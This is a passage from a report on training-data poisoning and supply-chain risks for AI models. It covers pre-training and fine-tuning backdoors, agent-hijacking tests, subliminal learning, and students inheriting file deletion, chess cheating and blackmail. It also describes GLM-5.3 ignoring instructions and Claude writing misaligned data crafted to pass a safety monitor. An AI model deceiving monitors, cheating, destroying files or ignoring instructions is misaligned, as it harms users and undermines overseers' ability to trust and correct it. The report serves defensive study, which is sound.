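One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The researchers also tested the result by continuing the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. The backdoor switched the model's language from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Putting many of them in the same training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to its weights to learn the backdoor.

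The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. These results matter to firms that collect fine-tuning data from crowd workers and open-source communities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such data as difficult to vet.

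The figure of 250 comes from tests of one backdoor and one style of document, so it may not hold for others. The researchers also tried nothing between 100 and 250. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do and more of a nuisance than a danger. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the figure has not been shown to hold for leading models, which are far larger. The main experiments stopped at the end of pre-training, but developers put a chat model through several more rounds of training before release. When the researchers simulated some of that later training, it removed their backdoors.

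### What later training removes

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive when a model is turned into a chatbot using clean data. The models had 600 million to 7 billion weights and were pre-trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of the four attacks survived. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat confidential instructions, and a third gave it a false belief or a preference for a product, with no trigger needed. The fourth, a backdoor for harmful requests, failed, perhaps because safety training works directly against that behaviour.

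The gibberish attack persisted even when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001%, or about a million tokens, only slightly more than twice what Souly and colleagues used. The two studies trained their models differently and used different poisoned documents, so their conflicting results on whether a gibberish backdoor lasts are hard to reconcile.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. The researchers pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that included the poison, then trained them further, without poison, as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They compared a rare trigger string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, with triggers made of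 ordinary text that already occurs on the target's computers.

| Study | Largest model | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison | Result after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | Survives |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | No measurable effect |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preference for one brand, no trigger | 0.1% | Shift falls from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points |
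| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running the attacker's program, ordinary trigger | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running the attacker's program, rare trigger | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running the attacker's program, rare trigger | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a bad command, so their percentages are higher than an ordinary attack success rate would be. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% for a single attempt, which is still a serious risk for an agent that reads the trigger many times a day. The agents almost never ran the program without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents in tests of ability.

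The form of the poison mattered a lot. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and gave the malicious command. Others described the link between the trigger and the command in plain prose, as if it were a fact about how some software works. With the ordinary trigger, the prose reached 92.7% and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean training teaches a model new ways of responding but does not correct false information it has learned. The prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like other technical documents.

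However, this backdoor took far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the agent ran the program on 1.4% of prompts, in an experiment that the researchers ran only once. Ten or more times as many documents can give a similar result by chance, and with 50,000 the rate was 0.8%. Unpoisoned models never gave the command, so the effect is real but weak. Across the experiments, a few hundred documents are enough for a simple backdoor at the end of pre-training, but nobody has shown that so few can plant a dangerous one that lasts.

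The studies also found opposite effects of model size. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues, whose models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights, found that larger ones kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. The kind of poison may explain the difference, since Hu and colleagues planted a command tied to a trigger, while Graf and colleagues planted a general preference. Relying on size for protection would be unwise, as would assuming that the upward trend continues in models a hundred times larger.

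### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that a large amount of clean data hardly weakened the effect of poison in fine-tuning, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it strengthened it.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for a list contained the same first name, the trigger. The lists contained no German words, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name. But when they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written in response to requests with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of prompts with the trigger in German and none of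 the others.

Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The researchers propose that, because the number-writing task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, either could be the reason for the hidden preference for German. In their account, the model learns to link the preference to the task, which is more prominent than the trigger, so the preference does not show in ordinary conversation. Clean lists involve the same task without the preference, which rules out the task and leaves the trigger.

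They express the idea in a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger does:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*)).

*p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones, while *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an *L* of about 3% on their own and about 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. Adding unrelated clean data leaves *L* at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the closeness to the measured 72% is weak evidence for the formula, but the formula explains why similar clean data matters.

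The effect also occurs outside German and outside language models. A small network for reading handwritten digits learned to misread digits with a white patch as sevens, though the poisoned examples covered only some of the digits. It misread the patched digits that those examples did not cover as sevens 9.8% of the time when trained on the poisoned examples alone, and 60.5% of the time after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits.

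This is a problem for a buyer who tests each delivery separately. A firm could fine-tune a trial model on a supplier's batch, question it thoroughly, and find nothing even if it happened to use the trigger. It could then create the backdoor itself by adding its own clean examples of the same task. Testing a model trained on the combined dataset would be better, although the tester would still have to guess the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source, such as a supplier's own templates, before mixing data, but they have not tested this. Their language experiments used only two small models and fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether pre-training on web text has the same problem. The effect also depends on the amount of poison, as one of the two models learned the backdoor without any clean lists once it had 50,000 poisoned ones.

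### Reading a sample by hand

Suppose a developer wants to audit the text for a 13-billion-weight model by having people read some of it. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents. If *k* of *N* documents are poisoned and the readers pick *n* at random, the chance that they meet at least one is

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With 250 poisoned documents in the dataset, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. For an even chance, readers would need to check about 720,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take 12,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

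At $20 an hour the work would cost $240,000, which a large developer could afford. The main obstacle is that the developer would have only an even chance of finding one poisoned document, and the other 249 would still be in the dataset. To bring the number down to 100, which was too few to work in the experiments, the developer would have to check about 60% of the dataset, or 156 million documents. The attacker could undo this work by planting a few hundred more poisoned documents.

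Sampling works much better on a small dataset. If 250 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model can therefore audit its own examples at little cost, but not the text the original developer used. The downloaded weights may already contain a backdoor.

All these figures assume that readers recognise poison. They would notice a page that breaks off into random characters, and a program that scans the whole dataset might too. But a speed-limit sign with a correct label, a list of numbers or a dull paragraph of technical prose would probably go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which the trigger never appears explicitly in the training text, so even a reader who knew what to search for would not find it.

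## Flaws in reused datasets and models that nobody planted

Carlini and colleagues found no clear sign that anyone had poisoned the image datasets they examined. Accidental faults are much easier to find. Popular datasets contain wrong labels, wrong licences, illegal pictures and working passwords, and everyone who downloads the data gets these too. Pre-trained models also pass on their faults, because fine-tuning leaves much of the original model in place. Attackers can exploit these faults without having planted them.

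### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of pictures, text and sound. Because checking every label by hand would have cost too much, they had a model predict each item's label without having trained on that item, and flagged the items where its prediction clearly disagreed with the existing label. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each of a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

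The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

| Dataset | Contents | Items | Wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 29,780 | 1.54% |
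| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10 million | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 50 million | 10.12% |

These are minimum figures because the workers saw only the items the model had flagged. In a second check, experts studied about 1,900 ImageNet pictures for an average of 67 seconds each, compared with the workers' 5 seconds. They objected to 16% of the labels the model had not flagged, which would bring ImageNet's error rate to nearly 20%. However, more than half of those objections concerned pictures that show two things when the label names only one. Without such cases, the estimate falls to about 9%.

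Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their order on the mislabelled pictures alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Large models seem to be better at learning the labellers' habitual mistakes, which raises their scores on a test set with the same mistakes. If about 9% of the test pictures were mislabelled instead of 3%, ResNet-18 would be a better choice than the larger ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 would still have the higher ordinary test score. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Cleanlab, the company behind the error-finding software they used, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paid for part of the work. They published all the errors they found, so anyone can check them.

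A firm that chooses a malware detector or a traffic-sign model by its test score could therefore pick the weaker one. Honest mistakes also make sabotage harder to detect. If 6% of the labels in a training set of a million pictures are wrong, the set contains 60,000 errors. An attacker who adds 250 false labels increases that number by only 0.4%, and a reviewer who finds one has no reason to think it was deliberate.

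### Licences that change on the way

People often build datasets from other people's datasets, and the original licences can get lost or altered in the process. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, from 44 popular collections. More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were listed as "unspecified", which the team reduced to 30% by searching the datasets' papers and code. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

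This is a legal problem first, because a company may train a commercial model on data it was never allowed to use commercially, and training is expensive and largely irreversible. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, whose developers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI data with a commercial restriction.

The licence errors matter for security mainly because they suggest that other records about a dataset are unreliable too. A licence is one of the few facts about a dataset that users have a financial reason to check. If licences are often missing or wrong, the records of who collected and edited the examples are unlikely to be better. The Flan Collection alone bundles 450 datasets. If one of them turned out to contain poisoned examples, a firm that had trained on a repackaged version might not be able to tell whether it was affected. The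 audit describes the situation in 2023, and some publishers may have corrected their entries since then.

### Illegal pictures and working passwords

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries in LAION-5B that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists of known material. Matching against these lists cannot find pictures that nobody has reported.

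The cleaned list also doesn't affect copies people already had. Possessing such pictures is a crime in many countries, so a company that downloaded the original collection may be breaking the law without knowing it. It can delete the files, but the only sure way to remove their effect on a model is to train a new one. The links were in a public dataset for more than a year and a half before the Stanford report, and poisoned pictures, which are much harder to recognise, could easily stay in one for longer.

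The web archive Common Crawl contains passwords and access keys that website developers wrote directly into their pages' code, where any visitor could read them. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding such leaks, scanned the archive of December 2024, which holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. The software tried to log in with each key it found and counted only those that worked. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports that the scan found 11,908 working keys and passwords on 2.76 million pages, or about 0.1% of the total, and that one key appeared 57,029 times.

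The title overstates the evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used Common Crawl, but its training text is not public, and filters usually discard most of the archive. Leon also did not test whether any model could reproduce a key. Language models sometimes repeat passages that appear many times in their training data, so they would be most likely to reproduce the key with 57,029 copies.

A more widespread risk is that models learn to write keys directly into code. A coding assistant trained on millions of pages that do this may suggest the same practice to its users, and expired or made-up keys are as harmful in this respect as working ones. Leon thinks the pages probably contribute to such suggestions but acknowledges that later training and the wording of the request also matter. After the scan, Truffle Security helped the services whose users were most affected revoke or replace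 several thousand keys. A revoked key is useless even if a model repeats it, but the habit is harder to correct because the insecure pages remain in the archive, where other developers can train on them.

### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Duke University's DukeMTMC, a dataset of videos recorded on its campus, went offline in June 2019 after a public backlash. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 later papers that still used the data, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, a larger study of nearly 1,000 papers, they identified derivative datasets and models as one reason harm from a dataset is hard to control.

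MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, shows how this happens. Microsoft removed it from its website in the same month, telling the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned subset with the faces already cropped. The group used this subset as the training data for a competition that year and published models it had trained on the subset.

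The objections to these datasets were about privacy, but a recall for security reasons would run into the same difficulty. A publisher who discovers poisoned data can repair the official version but cannot reach everyone who has a copy. If a copy has been renamed, its users would not recognise a warning about the original. Checksums would not help if the pictures have been cropped, since they no longer match the originals.

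### What a fine-tuned model keeps from its parent

The cheapest way to adapt an image model is to train only its last layer and leave the rest unchanged. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the last layer uses this list to choose an answer. An attacker who knows which public model a firm started from can download that model and get exactly the same earlier layers.

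*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang et al., 2018) showed that an attacker can use a public parent model to fool a model fine-tuned from it, without seeing the fine-tuned model's weights. Suppose a firm uses a fine-tuned face-recognition model to let employees into a building. The attacker makes small changes to a stranger's photograph until the public parent produces nearly the same list of numbers for it as for an employee's photograph. The firm's model contains the same layers, so its last layer receives nearly the same list and will probably give the employee's name. Retraining more of the layers makes this attack less reliable but requires more computing and usually more data.

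Biases can also survive fine-tuning. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a very simple model, which scores a picture *x* by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. In mathematical notation the score is *w* · *x*. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights by some multiple of a training picture, so after any number of steps on pictures *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

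*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Now take a pattern *v* that has no overlap with any of these pictures, which means that *x*ᵢ · *v* = 0 for all of them. The added terms then contribute nothing to the pattern's score, so

*w*(new) · *v* = *w*(old) · *v*.

The model reacts to the pattern exactly as it did before. Such patterns always exist when a dataset has fewer pictures than each picture has pixels, as small fine-tuning datasets usually do. Real networks are more complicated, so the researchers also ran experiments.

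Researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a model on the altered dataset and fine-tuned it on several other datasets that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to a test picture still made the fine-tuned models more likely to misclassify it. The effect was weaker when the researchers had retrained all the layers, but it did not depend on how many ImageNet pictures had carried the square.

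Ordinary features had similar effects. When every dog in the first dataset appeared with a person, and no cat did, the model learned to treat people as a sign of a dog, and still did after fine-tuning on pictures without people. A model first trained mostly on pictures of old men and young women still associated men with old age after the researchers retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

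In these cases the researchers had created or strengthened the bias themselves, but they also tested an unmodified ImageNet model, which associates yellow circles with tennis balls and a criss-cross pattern with chain-link fences. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has no class for either object, and laid the two patterns over the test images. Both patterns skewed the fine-tuned model's predictions but barely changed the distribution of predictions from a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. An attacker could look for such patterns in a public pre-trained model and then try them on models fine-tuned from it.

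Salman and colleagues found a remedy for the yellow square. They spread it evenly across all the classes in the fine-tuning data, so that it no longer predicted any class, and retrained every layer. When they retrained only the last layer, some of the effect remained. Retraining every layer gives up part of the saving from reuse, and the remedy works only for a bias that the new owner already knows about. Most of the experiments used one small type of image model, so they don't show how strongly such biases persist in a large language model.

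Each flaw is more serious because so many other models descend from the flawed one. Developers can adapt and rename an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. After investigating Chinese models with another committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American companies already use these models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Replacing one can take months. The committees' report is openly political and compares Chinese AI with Huawei's telephone equipment, but tracing the descendants of an American or European model would be just as difficult.

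### Government tests of Chinese models

Testers can also find security weaknesses in a released model without being able to say where they came from. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to be hijacked. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, website or document that the agent will read. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

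The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result matters more for a firm that runs a model for its own staff, because an outsider can carry out the attack without any wrongdoing by staff. NIST's summary gives the hijacking ratio of 12 without the underlying rates, so it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The tests therefore did not include any protection that DeepSeek adds to that service.

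The US government paid for the test, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is reason to be cautious about the framing, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. DeepSeek may have put less effort into training its models to resist hijacking, or the American developers may have been further ahead. Deliberate weakening is also possible, but nothing in the summary points to it. American models can be hijacked too. NIST reports that attackers in a public contest hijacked each of 13 leading models at least once.

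A later test makes it seem less likely that Chinese models are generally vulnerable to hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and none worked, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This favourable result for a Chinese model is more persuasive from an American agency than it would be from Z.ai, which published no hijacking results.

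The comparison with closed models was also somewhat uneven. CAISI tested those models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers run around the model, while GLM-5.2 had only what was in its weights. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing a model, since nobody supplies such filters with a download, but it is weaker evidence of which company trained its model better.

Good results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular found that a newer model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is a different fault from obeying a stranger's instructions, but either can make it unsafe to give an agent unsupervised access to a company's files.

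### Worse code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a stranger weakness in DeepSeek-R1. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with a short, irrelevant description of the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". It tried 121 versions of the description and ran each version of each task five times, making 30,250 requests in total. Another language model judged how secure each program was. In a sample of 85 cases, it agreed with a human reviewer 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

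CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security flaws when the prompt didn't say who the code was for. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority there, also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate trial, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group that looked complete but let anyone open the administrator's page. A website it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

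Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most extreme results, since the company gives an exact rate for only one combination. The numbers partly support this. Each description produced 250 programs, so a 27.2% rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 if the rate had stayed at 19%. The highest of 121 results is probably partly due to luck, but luck would not explain why the increases were linked to subjects that are sensitive in China.

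The explanation is also in dispute. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the company suggests that training for this purpose taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. Uren finds the concern justified. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who has proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices, treated the result as evidence of the Chinese Communist Party's hostile intentions. The experiment can't rule out a more mundane explanation, that the training data contained worse code alongside these subjects. CrowdStrike's account includes no response from DeepSeek. CrowdStrike ran the study itself and sells protection against security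 threats, so it benefits from the attention.

R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals, and a firm that downloads the model gets the same behaviour. CrowdStrike also found the insecure code in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers, and the effect was often even stronger there.

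For the user, the result is much like a backdoor, whatever the cause. Standard coding tests seldom mention Tibet, so they would miss the problem, but an organisation that works there might include the word in every request. CrowdStrike therefore advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. For a coding assistant, this means testing with their own instructions, customers and place names in the prompt.

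## Training data written by other AI models

DeepSeek used distillation to make the smaller model that CrowdStrike tested. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They do this because the teacher's answers can replace human work at a lower cost. Anyone who buys such data depends on a teacher that the supplier chose and may not have named.

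### What a teacher saves

A developer using this method collects questions, has the teacher model answer them, and fine-tunes the student model on the answers. If the teacher costs $10 per million output tokens, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $50. Paying experts $100 an answer would cost $1 million.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) distinguishes two forms of distillation. The student model can learn from text the teacher model wrote, or from the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token, which provides much more information per word. A finished dataset usually contains only text, so its buyer is limited to the first form.

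When the student model is being trained as an agent, it learns from recordings of the teacher's actions rather than from written answers. Developers increasingly use such recordings instead of "costly human demonstrations", according to *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025). In one method, called NNetNav, hundreds of copies of a model explore websites. Another copy labels each recording with a task it could demonstrate, and a third removes the recordings that make little sense.

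Synthetic data has advantages besides its price. A shop can train a customer-service agent on invented customers instead of real people's orders and addresses, although the teacher model may occasionally repeat personal details from its own training data. If the teacher writes everything in response to the developer's own questions, an attacker who buys an expired domain or edits Wikipedia at the right moment can affect the dataset only through the teacher's own training.

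### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) have since repeated the main experiment on open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

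Researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded any answer that was not a correctly formatted list. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a control student on lists that the model had written without the instruction.

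With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, several of the students named their teacher's favorite animal more often than the control did. The effect was stronger for politicians. The control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump did so in about 78%. Reading the lists would not have revealed the teacher's preference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

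A very simple model shows how this can happen. Let the student score an input *x* as *w* · *x*, and let the teacher have the weights *w* + *d*, where *d* is the change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's score differs from the student's by *d* · *x*. A training step that brings the student's score closer to the teacher's adds

*η* (*d* · *x*) *x*

to the student's weights, where *η* is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the trait, multiply it by *d*:

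*η* (*d* · *x*)² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so even an unrelated input either moves the student towards the trait or has no effect on it. But if the student starts from different weights *u*, the product becomes *η* ((*w* + *d* − *u*) · *x*)(*d* · *x*), which can be negative. Cloud and colleagues made a similar argument for real networks, under certain conditions. In their experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which started from different weights.

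### How much the starting point matters

Subliminal learning is unreliable even between copies of the same model. Van der Weijden's team found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, and Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists meant to promote those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most sceptical account of the effect. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same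 as in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. These findings offer limited reassurance to a small firm, which is likely to use LoRA to save money and may well keep the same instructions throughout.

Tang and colleagues did find the effect after retraining all 160 million weights of a model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table covers students that learned a teacher's favourite animal from number lists. A run counts as a success if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control student did.

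| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The teacher and student therefore don't need a shared starting point, contrary to the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), but without one the effect of number lists is usually tiny. The strongest results between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those for the word "bear",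 and removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect.

A preference passes from one model family to another more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a Gemma model with a hidden liking for Ronald Reagan answer everyday requests, then removed every answer that showed the liking. After training on 20,000 of the remaining answers, Qwen3-14B showed the preference on 96% of test questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 74% and Gemma-4-12B on 6%. Models trained on answers from a model without the preference never showed it. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, even when another model rewrote every answer.

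However, most of these datasets consisted entirely of the biased teacher's answers, and the effect depended more on the teacher's share of the data than on the number of examples. A firm that buys its whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier is therefore more exposed than one that mixes several sources. Mixing sources does not always remove the risk, though, since Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data brought out a backdoor.

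### Deleting files and cheating at chess

Agents can also inherit dangerous tendencies from the models that generate their training data. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then recorded it performing 400 harmless tasks. They discarded every recording that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained student models on the rest. Given an ambiguous task, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

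Three training runs gave rates between 8.8% and 59.8%, so testing a single student could be badly misleading. Students of a teacher that had learned only reversible actions also became more destructive, so some of the increase came from the form of the training. This general effect disappeared when agents could investigate a problem before acting, but the inherited effect remained. In a simulated environment that carried out the agents' commands, 33.9% of the students' attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

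Number lists can even transmit a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student model did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names, although it had seen neither names nor French in training. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. In both cases the teacher and student shared a base model, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which a buyer of text would not have. The researchers also transmitted the backdoor through text alone, but they used 4.5 million number lists to do it.

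Google DeepMind found a similar problem when it trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, on 10,000 answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*). The resulting model sometimes denied that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits largely disappeared when the training answers to the same prompts came from other companies' models.

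The researchers then tried to find the prompts responsible. For the confusion about dates, these were the roughly 7% of prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another model's removed the trait. Google DeepMind doubts that this was subliminal learning, because the teacher and student had different starting points. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, though the answers may also have contained mild signs of the traits that the filters missed. Google DeepMind had more success changing the teacher than filtering its answers.

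### Data written to pass a safety screen

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a teacher that, unlike the one in the experiments above, was trying to deceive. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude write examples intended to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it pursues harmful aims its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts.

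The test deliberately favoured the attacker. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and an outside attacker would not normally be able to practise on the company's monitor. However, a smaller firm is likely to screen the data it buys with a publicly available model, which an attacker can download and practise on.

### Three ways to poison an agent

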